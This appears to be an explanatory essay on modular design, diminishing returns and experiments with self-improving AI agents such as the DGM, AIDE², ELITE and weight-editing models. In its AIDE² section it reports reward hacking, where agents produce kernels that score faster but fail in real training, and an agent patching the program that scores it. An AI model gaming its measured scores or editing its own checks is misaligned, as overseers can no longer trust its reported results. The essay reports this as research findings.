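Basnet and Magee (2017), in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*, tested the model's main prediction on 27 technologies, including batteries, wind power and medical scanners, whose performance had improved by between 3% and 65% a year. To estimate connectivity, they counted how often patents used six words that tend to signal unwanted interactions, such as "prevent" and "undesirable". Technologies with fewer of these words tended to improve faster. The correlation between the improvement rate and the inverse of the word count was 0.56, which accounts for a little under a third of the variation. The test is rough, because patent lawyers also use these words for problems unrelated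 to interactions, but it still provides useful support for the theory.

Some technologies are harder to divide than others for physical reasons. The engineer Daniel Whitney, whose work Basnet and Magee used, points out that the parts of a high-power machine must match one another to transfer energy efficiently, and that they produce side effects such as heat. Computer chips process information at very low power, so designers can isolate their parts. Physics doesn't prevent engineers from isolating the parts of an AI system either, but gradient descent doesn't favour keeping a network's skills separate unless doing so reduces the error.

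### When simulated networks evolve modules

Biologists have a similar puzzle. Modules make it easier for a species to adapt in the future, but natural selection can't favour a trait because it will be useful later. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found one possible answer by evolving simulated logic circuits. Each circuit had to check whether the inputs within each of two pairs differed, then combine the results. Every 20 generations, the goal switched between requiring a difference in both pairs and requiring a difference in at least one. Circuits with a fixed goal became tangled, but those with the switching goal evolved a separate part for each pair, so they could adjust to each switch with a few changes.

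*An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) reports that changing the goal in this way can also make evolution much faster than keeping it constant. However, the goals have to share the same smaller problems. A circuit that has evolved to compare pairs of inputs gets no benefit from that ability if its next task doesn't use it.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved networks with modules without changing the goal. The networks received eight pixels as input and were selected for detecting whether there was an object on both the left and the right. In one set of trials, selection depended only on the share of correct answers. In another, it also favoured shorter connections, though this affected selection only a quarter of the time. After 25,000 generations, 56% of the networks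 selected for shorter connections had separate modules for left and right, and none of the others did. The typical network selected for shorter connections also answered every case correctly, compared with 98% of cases for the typical network selected only for correct answers.

The researchers then took networks that had already reached a perfect score, changed the question to whether there was an object on either side, and measured how long each kind of network needed to reach a perfect score again. They also tested the reverse change.

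| Change of task | With connection costs | Without connection costs |
|---|---|---|
| "Both sides" to "either side" | 3 generations | 65 generations |
| "Either side" to "both sides" | 12 generations | 222.5 generations |

These differences are large, but the new task suited the modules perfectly because part of it was still recognising an object on each side. The experiment shows that modules help when the next problem recombines parts of the last one. Clune and colleagues also found many tangled networks with perfect scores, so selecting for performance alone does little to favour modules. They note that the best possible tangled design usually beats the best possible modular one. But modular designs are often better in practice because good ones are easier to find.

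A later study, *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015), found that connection costs also produced modules within modules, as Simon would have expected. This nesting helped networks adapt to new tasks even after the researchers accounted for modularity.

The advantage of modules can disappear when the training method changes. In *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems* (Bullinaria, 2001), small networks learned to identify which of nine patterns was present and which of nine positions it occupied. The networks' layout evolved over many generations, and each new network learned its weights from scratch. Separate modules for pattern and position evolved when training minimised squared error. No modules evolved when it minimised cross-entropy, another common measure of error, and these networks learned better than the modular ones. With twice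 as many hidden units, even the squared-error networks evolved modules only some of the time.

Language models normally train on cross-entropy. A network with 18 hidden units is a poor guide to one with billions of weights, and Han and colleagues did find specialised neurons in language models. But Bullinaria's result is a good reason not to assume that separate tasks always need separate parts, because a better learning rule may remove the interference that made modules useful.

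### Changing anything changes everything

Engineers who maintain machine-learning systems have trouble keeping the parts separate. Sculley, Holt and colleagues describe this problem from their experience at Google in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Ordinary software has boundaries that let a programmer rewrite one function without touching the others. A trained model mixes all its inputs together, so changing one input may change the best weights for all the others. The same applies to changes in the training settings and the choice of data. They call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything".

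Using several models instead of one does not necessarily help. Suppose three models vote on each answer, and each is right 80% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. An engineer then improves the first model to 85%, but all its remaining mistakes now fall on questions that the second model also gets wrong, while the third model's mistakes remain independent of theirs. The majority is then right only 84% of the time, so the change that improved one model has made the whole system worse.

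A similar problem arises when engineers build one model to correct another's mistakes, then a third to correct the second. The later models depend on the exact mistakes of the earlier ones, so fixing the first can make the final output worse. Sculley and colleagues call this an "improvement deadlock", because engineers can't improve any single part without damaging the whole. Other teams may also use a model's output without telling the people who maintain it. These systems have modules in the everyday sense, but changing one affects many others, so their connectivity is high.

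Something similar happens inside a single network when it learns one thing after another. In 1989, the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to other numbers and then taught it to add two. It soon lost most of what it had learned about adding one. Researchers call this problem catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the examples used to teach a new skill contain no information about which weights an old skill needs. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), one of many recent papers that cite McCloskey and Cohen, proposes a way to restore damaged abilities without retraining.

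Large language models also forget general abilities when engineers train them further for a particular purpose. *HyperRepair* (2026) is about recovering these abilities, and *CapTrack* (2026) is about measuring their loss.

In *The Role of Bio-Inspired Modularity in General Learning*, StClair, Hahn and Barenholtz (2021) propose dividing a network into regions with boundaries that training cannot cross. The regions could still exchange signals, but learning in one would leave the others intact. They argue that brains have specialised structures partly for this reason, but report no experiments. *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity* provides some indirect support by describing how modules can arise in simulated gene networks that have to gain new patterns of activity while preserving old ones.

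Engineers already have several other ways to reduce forgetting. They can mix old examples with the new ones, which takes extra computation. They can estimate which weights matter most for old tasks and slow changes to them, as DeepMind researchers did in 2017 with a network that learned a series of Atari games. They can also leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on, which they can remove if it causes trouble. Reinforcement learning may cause less forgetting than training on example answers, according to work by Song Lai and colleagues cited in *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026).

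Only the add-on is clearly a modular solution, but the boundary that prevents new training from damaging old skills also prevents it from improving them. If learning to prove theorems would have made a model better at writing software, an add-on active only during proofs loses that benefit. StClair and colleagues want a learner that keeps its old skills and uses them to learn new ones faster, but they don't explain how a network could select which influences to let through.

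### Improvements that reach every task

The main argument on the other side is that a gain in a shared core can reach every task that uses it. *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* adds a financial argument. It calculates that in work such as selling insurance, where better predictions make money as they do in betting, each further gain in accuracy is worth much less than the last. If each gain is worth half the previous one, for example, all future gains together are worth no more than the one just made. A system that couldn't transfer gains between subjects would face these falling returns in one subject after another. Investors might then find better uses for their money, and AI far beyond human ability might never be built, even if it were possible.

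A commenter asked why an AI that can run many copies in parallel couldn't simply learn all the subjects. That is a strong objection, because learning each subject gets cheaper as computing does, and a company pays for it only once, however many copies it runs. The author also admits that returns may rise in a contest where the winner takes most of the prize. The essay gives good reasons to expect a shared core to speed up progress, but much weaker reasons to expect progress to stop without one.

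Suppose, for illustration, that a system performs 100 tasks, and that a change to its core has a 1% chance of harming each task, independently of the others, and improves the rest. The chance that the change harms no task is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the developers insist that no task gets worse, they will have to try 2.7 core changes on average to find one they can keep.

Suppose the system has a separate module for each task, and a change to a module has the same 1% chance of doing harm. The developers need 100 successful changes to improve every task, which takes about 101 tries. The table shows how the comparison changes with the risk of harm.

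| Chance of harming each task | Tries for one harmless core change | Tries for 100 harmless module changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 | 101 |
| 5% | 169 | 105 |
| 10% | about 37,600 | 111 |

The shared core does much better than the specialised parts when the risk is small, but very badly when the risk is large. The two break even at a risk of about 4.5%.

The amount of work testing takes can also change the answer. If the developers test the tasks one by one and abandon a core change at the first failure, they are in the same position as Tempus. His formula, with $k = 100$ and $p = 0.01$, gives an average of 173 tests, compared with 101 for the modules. The shared core is still far better if inventing a change takes much more work than testing it, but the modules are slightly better if most of the work is in testing.

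Most developers would accept an update that makes some tasks worse. Gradient descent minimises the average error, so it can make one task slightly worse while improving 99 others, and customers usually accept a new model with the same trade-off. This favours the shared core in most cases. The trade-off is riskier when the harmed task is rare but important, because the average error barely changes. Sculley and colleagues therefore recommend measuring performance separately on different slices of the data.

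### When the system makes its own improvements

These calculations assume that people outside the system are making the changes. A system that improves itself may be able to try changes faster as it gets better. In the model of McNerney and colleagues, with $\gamma$ equal to 1 and a connectivity of 1, each tenfold gain takes ten times as many attempts as the last. A system that has become ten times better must therefore make attempts ten times as fast for these gains to keep arriving at regular intervals. With a connectivity of 3, it must make them a thousand times as fast. Progress slows if the system falls short of this rate and accelerates if it exceeds it. This threshold is much like Yudkowsky's $k$ of one. Modular design makes it easier to reach, as would a core whose changes help all the parts at once.

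A better part speeds up later improvement only if the improvement process uses that part. Better protein-folding predictions may be worth billions of dollars to a drug company, but they don't help an AI rewrite its own training code. In AIDE², the agent's gains did not carry over into the process of improving it, because the program that rewrote the agent stayed the same. Recursion is more likely in a system with one general model, since the model being improved can also propose the next change. But a modular system can get the same effect without improving every part. If only five of its hundred modules help design and test changes, improving those five is enough.

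Even then, the slowest stage limits the gain. Suppose one round of improvement takes ten days: one to choose a change, four to write the code, four to train the new version and one to test it. If an AI makes coding ten times as fast, the round takes 6.4 days, so improvement is about one and a half times as fast. If coding takes no time at all, the round still takes six days.

The gain can be even smaller if projects overlap. Suppose a laboratory has one team of programmers and one cluster of computers, and both are always busy. Coding and training each take four days per version, so the laboratory can finish a new version every four days. Making the coding instantaneous would not increase that rate, because the cluster would still take four days to train each version.

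The AI could help by finding a training method that needs less computation, or a small experiment that reliably predicts the result of a large one. This takes research skill, which a system that had only become faster at programming might lack. A general learner is more likely to have improved at both research and programming, provided that its gains transfer from one to the other.

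## Experiments with AI systems that modify themselves

Researchers have recently built AI systems that rewrite themselves, which makes it possible to test some of these ideas about speed, transfer and side effects. Most experiments let an agent change its scaffold but not its weights, which is easier because a scaffold is ordinary code. A few newer experiments let a language model change its weights.

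### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

In 2025, Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), the coding agent that replaces Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. One cycle has four steps:

1. The DGM chooses a parent from an archive of earlier versions of the agent. Versions with high scores are more likely to become parents, and so are versions with few working offspring.
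2. A fixed program looks at the parent's code and test results and writes an instruction for improving it. The instruction might be to add a way of opening only part of a long file.
3. The parent carries out the instruction on a copy of its own code.
4. The copy attempts a set of programming tasks. If it works, it joins the archive with its score.

The archive keeps mediocre versions as well as good ones, because a change that lowers the score may lead to a better design several versions later.

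An agent that becomes a better programmer also becomes better at the third step, in which the parent edits the code. But it can't rewrite the program that selects what to improve. The benefit also depends on the task and the self-modification both being programming. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes poetry, which would not necessarily get better at editing its own code by getting better at writing poems.

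### Letting the improver change itself

A hyperagent is a single Python program that combines a task agent, which does the job, with a meta agent, which can edit any part of the program, including itself. Both agents start out very simple. The task agent makes a single call to a language model, and the meta agent receives the location of the code, the earlier test results and the number of rounds left. Like the DGM, the system keeps an archive of versions. In the main experiments, people set fixed rules for scoring versions and choosing parents.

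On programming exercises, hyperagents improved about as much as the DGM, although nobody had designed them for programming. They did much better than earlier self-improving systems at predicting which scientific papers reviewers would accept and at designing rewards for training robots. When the researchers removed either the self-improvement or the archive, the hyperagents improved little or not at all.

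The most important test was whether the meta agents themselves had got better at making improvements. They had given themselves a memory that lasted from one round to the next and a way of tracking performance. The researchers took hyperagents developed on paper review and robotics and tested them on a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They were still good at producing better task agents, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent, not the transferred task agent.

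This is some of the best evidence so far that a system can improve its ability to improve. It also gives some support to both sides of the older debate. The improver was a separate part that researchers could move to a new job, which fits the modular view, and what it had learned was general enough to be useful there. But an agent needs to invent memory and record-keeping only once, so the gain may not repeat. Zhang and colleagues say that their results, from a limited set of tasks and a frozen language model, do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

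### AIDE² and eight days of rewriting

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI in which an outer program rewrites an agent that does AI research. The research agent receives working code for a task, such as training a model to make predictions, and keeps editing the code to raise its score until the agent has spent a fixed sum of money. The outer program, itself an agent, grades each rewrite using data the research agent cannot access, and keeps the rewrite only if its grade beats the best so far. Because the budget is fixed, a research agent can't get a better grade simply by spending more.

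In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven, which raised the grade from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that Weco's staff had developed over two years scored 0.749. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites. About a quarter of the graded rewrites that failed had beaten the current version on the scores the research agents could see, so grading on hidden data prevented many mistakes.

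The researchers then compared four agents on benchmarks that had played no part in the run.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | After 47 steps | After 85 steps | Built by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming contests (performance score) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| Machine-learning competitions (average percentile) | 67.8 | 73.0 | 72.2 | 70.8 |
| Machine-learning research code (average improvement) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
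| Weather forecasting (gain in skill) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

The final agent clearly beat the human-built one in programming contests. Its leads on the two machine-learning benchmarks are too small to be strong evidence, and the weather benchmark is a single task that each agent attempted three times. Still, the final agent did much better than the starting agent on all four. Weather forecasting was also unlike any of the tasks AIDE² had used to choose its rewrites.

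The changes help to explain why the gains transferred, since better search and note-keeping are useful for almost any research task. The starting agent always worked on its best solution so far and put the whole history of its attempts into every prompt. The final agent switched between five strategies, from cautious edits to aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it continued its best solution under a different strategy. It also replaced the history with a short summary, which made prompts 7 to 50 times shorter by the end of a run, depending on the benchmark.

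Some of the new code had no effect. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but when the researchers replayed the test runs, they found that the rule had never changed a choice. They also found the evolved agents hard to interpret and could not tell which parts were responsible for the gains. A scaffold that starts as separate pieces of code may become tangled as a system keeps editing it.

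The research agents used Gemini 3 Flash throughout the run, but the final scaffold also improved the contest scores of two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. With a larger budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 in the new scaffold, while Fable 5 scored 1796 in the original one. In these contests, improving the scaffold therefore raised the score more than switching to a much better model. The gains were smaller in machine-learning competitions, where Fable 5 showed no detectable gain.

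Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, or raising a measured score without achieving what the score is supposed to measure. They asked agents to speed up kernels, small programs that do the heavy calculations on AI chips. They counted a kernel as a hack if it ran more than 2% faster alone but lost over half of that speed-up, or crashed, when used to train a real model. The hack rate fell from 55% for the starting agent to 32% for the final one, although nobody had selected agents for a lower rate. The human-built agent's rate was 39%. However, this measure can count honest failures as hacks, and it covers only 38 cases.

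A scoring program had a bug that made every test case fail if any one of them failed, and the agent added a patch to prevent this. The repair was sensible, but it deserved more caution than it received, because an agent that can fix the program that scores it may also be able to make the tests easier to pass.

In the main AIDE² run, the human-built agent did all the rewriting. The researchers later tested both agents in that role, with three 50-step runs each. The average final grade was 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-built one. The improved agent came close to its final grade in about 20 steps and the human-built one in about 40, but three runs each are too few to show that this difference is real. AIDE² is therefore good evidence of repeated, transferable improvement, but not that the improved agent is better at rewriting.

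### ELITE and the merging of changes

The DGM and AIDE² judge each version of an agent as a whole, so if a version contains one good change and one bad one, they keep or discard both. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, which tries to combine the good changes from several versions. This can work only if the changes are independent enough, so ELITE directly tests how modular an agent's scaffold is.

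1. A language model reads the agent's code, identifies weaknesses and proposes seven separate improvements.
2. The agent makes each improvement in a separate copy of the same parent.
3. Simple automatic checks reject copies that don't run, lack required functions or change files they shouldn't.
4. The language model compares the remaining copies. It looks for changes that complement, duplicate or conflict with one another, and for changes that are unfinished or needlessly complicated.
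5. It writes a compatible set of changes into a new version. If this passes stricter checks, it becomes the next parent. Otherwise the old parent stays.

No version attempts a benchmark task at any point in this process.

In one round, a copy of the agent had learned to report a program's exit code, the number that shows whether the program failed, but it timed out when the program printed a lot of text. Another copy could read long outputs but did not report the exit code. The merged version read 100,000 lines of output and correctly reported exit code 7.

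Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with their own runs of the DGM and of the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which chooses parents by how well their descendants perform. All three started from the same agent and used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The benchmarks were SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Verified, which are sets of real software problems, and Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. The scores are averages over three runs.

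| System | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | – | – |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 43.2 hours | $45 |
| HGM | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 15.7 hours | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 4.9 hours | $8 |

The DGM and HGM chose among versions by testing them on the same sixty SWE-bench Pro problems reported in the table, which inflates their scores in that column. Almost none of their gains carried over to the other two benchmarks. ELITE, which had no test results to overfit, made gains that did carry over. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the DGM's and HGM's gains carried over better, but ELITE still did best on both of the other benchmarks.

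ELITE's scaffolds also worked with a different model from the one that developed them. The scaffold from the DeepSeek runs was the best of the three on every benchmark when used with Qwen. ELITE also raised the score of an established coding agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 from 71.7% to 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and by six to eight points on the other benchmarks.

The researchers checked whether merging was responsible by replacing it with a rule that tested the seven copies and kept the best. The best copy scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, six points more than merging, but seven points less on Polyglot and three less on SWE-bench Verified. Putting all seven improvements into one copy from the start did worse than merging on all three benchmarks. Merging seems to help with transfer, although the researchers ran each alternative only once.

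The first successful round of one run is less encouraging for the modular view. The seven copies started at 60%, and six of them rose to between 76.7% and 83.3%. If the changes had fixed failures independently, combining just three of them should have raised the score to about 92%. The merged version scored 81.7%, slightly below the best single copy. Most of the changes had probably fixed the same failures in different ways, so the parts were less independent than they looked in the code. A single focused change cut the seventh copy's score to 3.3%.

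That run accepted five merged versions over ten rounds and reached 86.7%. The first version accounted for 21.7 of the 26.7 points gained, and two later versions made the agent worse. Progress slowed quickly, as it does in most models of improvement with a fixed set of parts.

### SEAL writes its own training data

Some systems change the weights instead. Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues published one such method, SEAL (Self-Adapting Language Models), in 2025. The model writes its own training examples and can also choose training settings, and gradient descent then updates the weights. As Zhou and colleagues explain, the updated model's performance on a task becomes a reward, which teaches the model to write more useful training material.

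SEAL therefore uses one update to teach the model the content of the examples and another to teach it how to write them. The second update is a step towards recursion, since the model gets better at producing its own updates. But people designed the reward and the training rule, and neither changes. The method also takes a lot of compute, because the only way to find out whether a set of examples is useful is to train on it and test the result. The updates are ordinary training, so they can make the model forget older skills.

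### A model that edits its own weights

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a Qwen model with 27 billion weights edit itself without gradient descent. They gave the model its graded answers to practice mathematics problems and a Python session in which it could read and replace its weights. The model could run itself up to twenty times per session to test an edit or record its internal activity. The software blocked any attempt to calculate gradients or use a training program.

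In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers had reached the length limit before they were finished, but 96% of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity in twenty finished answers with that in twenty unfinished ones and calculated the average difference. This gave a direction $u$ in the long list of numbers that passes between layers. The model then weakened what one of its early layers wrote along that direction by 5%:

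$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,u u^{\top} W$$

$W$ is a matrix of weights that produces part of the layer's output, and $u$ is a vector of length one. For example, if the output is (10, 4) and $u$ points along the first coordinate, the new output is (9.5, 4). The model's accuracy on 490 problems it had not seen rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The researchers then added a safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, their software tested it once on 256 practice problems the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight sessions it withdrew five times and submitted three edits, which raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 percentage points. The smallest gain could easily be chance. The largest came from adding 0.5 to one setting in all 48 layers of a certain type. This reduced the number of answers that ran out of space, so much of the gain may have come from finishing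 more answers rather than from better mathematics.

Each of the eight sessions started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one, so the gains did not build on one another and no improved model ever edited itself. Fan and colleagues say that the model's accuracy "only rises" over the sessions, but three gains in random order would run from smallest to largest one time in six. The experiment shows that a model can make a useful change to its weights, which is only the first step in a recursive process.

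Smaller models from the same family failed in different ways. The model with 2 billion weights could hardly write working code and made no edit. The one with 4 billion added random noise to its weights, then solved none of its own test problems, and eventually withdrew all its edits. The one with 9 billion submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. These results are consistent with Hall's suggestion that self-improvement requires a minimum level of ability, but a single session for each of the smaller models is weak evidence of where that minimum lies.

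The researchers also asked the 27-billion-weight model to repair a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one matrix with strong random noise, after which the copy solved no problems. The undamaged model identified the right matrix from a weight 1,397 times the typical size. It then capped the extreme values in that matrix and in 19 others. Accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the original model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, accuracy rose to 55.0%, so the 19 unnecessary changes had lowered accuracy by 22 percentage points.

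Although the model had worked only on text problems, its repair raised the copy's accuracy on image tasks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the original. The fault was in a shared part, so repairing it helped everything that depended on that part. A single repair is unlikely to help as broadly with real weaknesses, because they rarely have one cause in one place.

### Whether fixed weights set a ceiling

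The scaffold experiments raise the question of how far a system can go without changing its weights. Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, compare such a system to a craftsman who can improve his workshop but not his hands. They argue that it must eventually level off, based on two assumptions:

- Rewriting the scaffold can make new changes possible while the weights stay the same. For example, an agent might write a script that runs one test in isolation, and then be able to check repairs it could not check before.
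- For any given weights $W$, there is a maximum quality $V^*(W)$ that the system cannot exceed with any scaffold the model can build.

The proof is short. Suppose the quality starts at $V_0$ and rises by a positive amount $\eta_t$ in round $t$. The total can never pass the maximum, so for any number of rounds $T$

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t \le V^*(W) - V_0$$

If the total gain is limited, positive gains must shrink towards zero. For example, if the quality starts at 0.6 and the maximum is 0.9, there can be at most thirty gains of 0.01 or more. To exceed $V^*(W)$, a system must change its weights or its architecture.

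The assumption of a maximum is enough by itself to imply that progress levels off. The assumption about new changes explains why progress might still be fast, or speed up for a while, before the system reaches that maximum. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues conclude that an auditor who checks only whether the weights have changed could miss important improvements.

The proof is correct, but it assumes that a maximum exists, which is already most of the conclusion, and it doesn't show how high that maximum is. The contest results for Gemini 3 Flash suggest that it may be far above what a model achieves in its first scaffold. A scaffold can also include other programs, so a capable enough model could write a program that trains a better model, then use that better model as a tool. The first model's weights would never change, but they would no longer limit the system in any useful sense. The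 argument matters in practice only if it excludes such scaffolds.

Adding agents does not necessarily help. Choosing the best answer from several agents can match the best agent's maximum but not exceed it. A majority vote can do better than any single agent, but only if the agents fail on different tasks. To test this, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave 55 real software problems to 30 agents, made up of five runs for each combination of two Claude models and three kinds of feedback.

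On 23 of the 55 problems, at least half of the 30 agents failed, and on at least one problem they all did. The average agent failed 35.6% of the time. If the agents had failed independently at that rate, a vote among them would have gone wrong on only about four problems. Some of the overlap must come from problems that are hard for any agent, but the result supports the worry that a community of copies would lack the variety that Hall thought made science work. The test doesn't show what would happen with models from several companies, which might fail on different problems.

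No good evidence yet shows that fixed weights cause coding agents to level off. In the benchmark experiment, each extra round of revision helped less than the one before. In 401 real programming sessions, the amount of code changed also fell steadily from one saved version to the next. But 9,395 sessions from before AI tools show the same pattern, so it can occur without a language model.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a better experiment but do not run it. Researchers would keep one model fixed, add abilities to its scaffold one at a time, and measure the gain from each addition and the number of tasks the agent could solve given many attempts. If that number kept growing, the scaffold would be extending what the agent can do, not just helping it solve the same tasks sooner. Repeating the experiment with a stronger model would show whether the model's weights set a limit that matters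 in practice.

### The cost of checking changes

Testing changes can take far more computation than making them. In the comparison by Ren and colleagues, the DGM ran 810 task attempts and used about 2.9 billion tokens, while ELITE ran none and used about 80 million. Testing was also the main expense in AIDE². Srikanth and colleagues used a powerful model to propose rewrites and a cheaper one for the research agents being tested. They still could not afford enough runs to determine whether the improved agent was better at making improvements, the most important question for recursive self-improvement.

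Small gains are especially hard to confirm. If an agent solves 80% of a random set of sixty tasks, the standard error of that score is about five percentage points. Reducing that error to one point takes 1,600 tasks. In general, detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many tests. Fan and colleagues collected 3,920 answers from each version of their model to confirm the gain of 1.1 points, which was only just statistically significant. Comparing both versions on the same tasks, as they did, helps, but smaller gains still need more tests. As a system's returns diminish, its improvements therefore become harder to confirm as well as harder to find.

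Scoring mistakes can also have lasting effects. In AIDE², a version that gets a high score by luck becomes the starting point for every later rewrite, and a better version may then fail to beat that score.

With separate parts, some checks take much less work. ELITE's automatic checks only confirm that the code runs and follows certain rules, but without them its average score across the three benchmarks fell from 76.1% to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks can't detect a change that works as intended but makes the agent worse, so two of the five versions accepted in the ten-round run were worse than the ones they replaced. ELITE avoids the work of testing during the search, but somebody still has to test the final agent before relying on it.

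### Scaffold changes and weight changes compared

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, find that scaffold changes are typically faster and easier to reverse, while weight changes are slower but give more stable gains across many tasks. The experiments mostly show the same difference in the time and resources needed. A complete run of ELITE with DeepSeek took about five hours and eight dollars, whereas SEAL has to train and test a model to judge its own training examples. Direct weight editing is a partial exception, since the sessions with the largest gains took only a few hours on one graphics processor.

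Restoring a saved version reverses a change to either the scaffold or the weights, but it is harder to remove one change and keep everything that came after it. With a scaffold, an engineer can often read the code and see what depends on what, though this gets harder over time, as it did with the evolved agents in AIDE². Gradient descent spreads each update across many weights, so an engineer usually can't remove it as a single piece. An edit that adds 0.5 to a known setting is as easy to undo as a line of code, but its effects on the rest of the model are much harder to predict.

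Scaffold changes and weight changes are general in different ways. The scaffolds from AIDE² and ELITE helped several different models, while an edit to one model's weights would normally be useless in another. But a weight change stays with the model wherever it is used, and can improve or worsen its performance on every task. So far in these experiments, scaffold changes have been cheaper and safer to reverse, and there is more evidence that they transfer to new tasks and models. The most widely useful ones improved search and memory, which almost every task needs.

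## Whether AI laboratories' gains come from a few insights or many small ones

AIDE² and ELITE rewrote a single agent, and each run finished within days. Companies that build language models have been running a much larger loop for years, with staff using each model to help develop the next. If Hanson is right about innovation, most progress in this loop should come from many small improvements spread over many developers, so no company should get far ahead. If Yudkowsky is right, a few large insights should matter most, and a developer that found one and kept it secret could leave the others behind.

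The size of an improvement doesn't determine who can use it. Rivals can copy a large insight once somebody publishes it, while a company may keep hundreds of small tricks secret.

### How an improvement reaches the next model

Developing a model involves several kinds of work, and AI can help with all of them.

| Part of the work | Example of an improvement | Effect on the next model |
|---|---|---|
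| Data | A model writes practice problems or filters out bad text | It learns from better examples |
| Training code | An agent fixes a fault that interrupts training | Less computing time goes to waste |
| Chip-level code | An agent speeds up a calculation that training repeats constantly | It gets more training for the same money |
| Architecture | Researchers find a network design that learns more from each example | It has the new design, usually after training from scratch |
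| Evaluation | A new test exposes weaknesses that older tests missed | Staff choose better among all the other changes |

Separate teams can work on these parts at the same time, so the laboratory's work is quite modular, even though most of it goes into producing one set of weights. The teams' gains multiply. If better data and faster chip-level code each make training 10% more efficient, together they make it 21% more efficient. Chip-level code is the easiest part to improve in isolation, because a faster calculation should give almost the same answer as before. But changing the mixture of training data may affect every skill the model has.

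IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 378 types. Hanson would probably take this as support for his side, but the count doesn't measure how much each type contributes, and one of the 378 could account for most of the progress.

### AlphaEvolve's 1% gain

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which the company introduced in May 2025, gives an unusually clear example of a small gain. It uses Gemini models to improve computer programs:

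1. People supply a working program, mark the parts that may change, and write an evaluator, which is a second program that scores any version of the first.
2. AlphaEvolve takes promising earlier versions from an archive and puts them in a prompt.
3. Gemini proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the new versions, and AlphaEvolve adds the promising ones to the archive.

Engineers used AlphaEvolve to speed up a kernel that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. The matrices are too large for a chip's fast memory, so a rule determines how to cut them into blocks. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule using half of a collection of realistic matrix sizes, and the engineers tested the result on the other half. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written. This reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.

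These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time. A 23% increase in speed cuts its running time by about 19%, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Halving total training time would take 69 successive reductions of 1%.

Gemini had helped to cut the cost of training its own successor by 1%. This is a feedback loop, but its effect was tiny. Cheaper training doesn't in itself produce a better programmer, and spending the saving on 1% more training would hardly change what the model can do. AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity, which is worth a great deal of money to Google but is another small gain.

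The improvements AlphaEvolve found are about the size Hanson expected. But they all came from the same general method, which engineers can use on any program whose results a computer can score. If a laboratory can find such improvements cheaply enough, it may find hundreds at a time.

### How much progress came from the transformer

In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues analysed more than 200 test results for language models released between 2012 and 2023. They estimate that better methods halved the computation needed to reach a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. They also estimate that the transformer improved performance as much as using 3 to 46 times as much computation would have. At the average pace, progress would take between one and almost four years to achieve the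 same saving, so the transformer was a big advance, but most of the gains over the period came from other improvements.

Earlier estimates implied that training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, but Hans Gundlach and colleagues could explain only a small part of that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed important innovations from small models to measure how much each had helped, and these accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Drawing on other research, they estimated that the remaining innovations gave less than another tenfold, for a combined gain of less than a hundredfold.

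They then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time, at several levels of computation. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, while the advantage of most other innovations they tested hardly changed. By extrapolating to larger models, they could account for a 6,930-fold gain, most of it from the switch to transformers.

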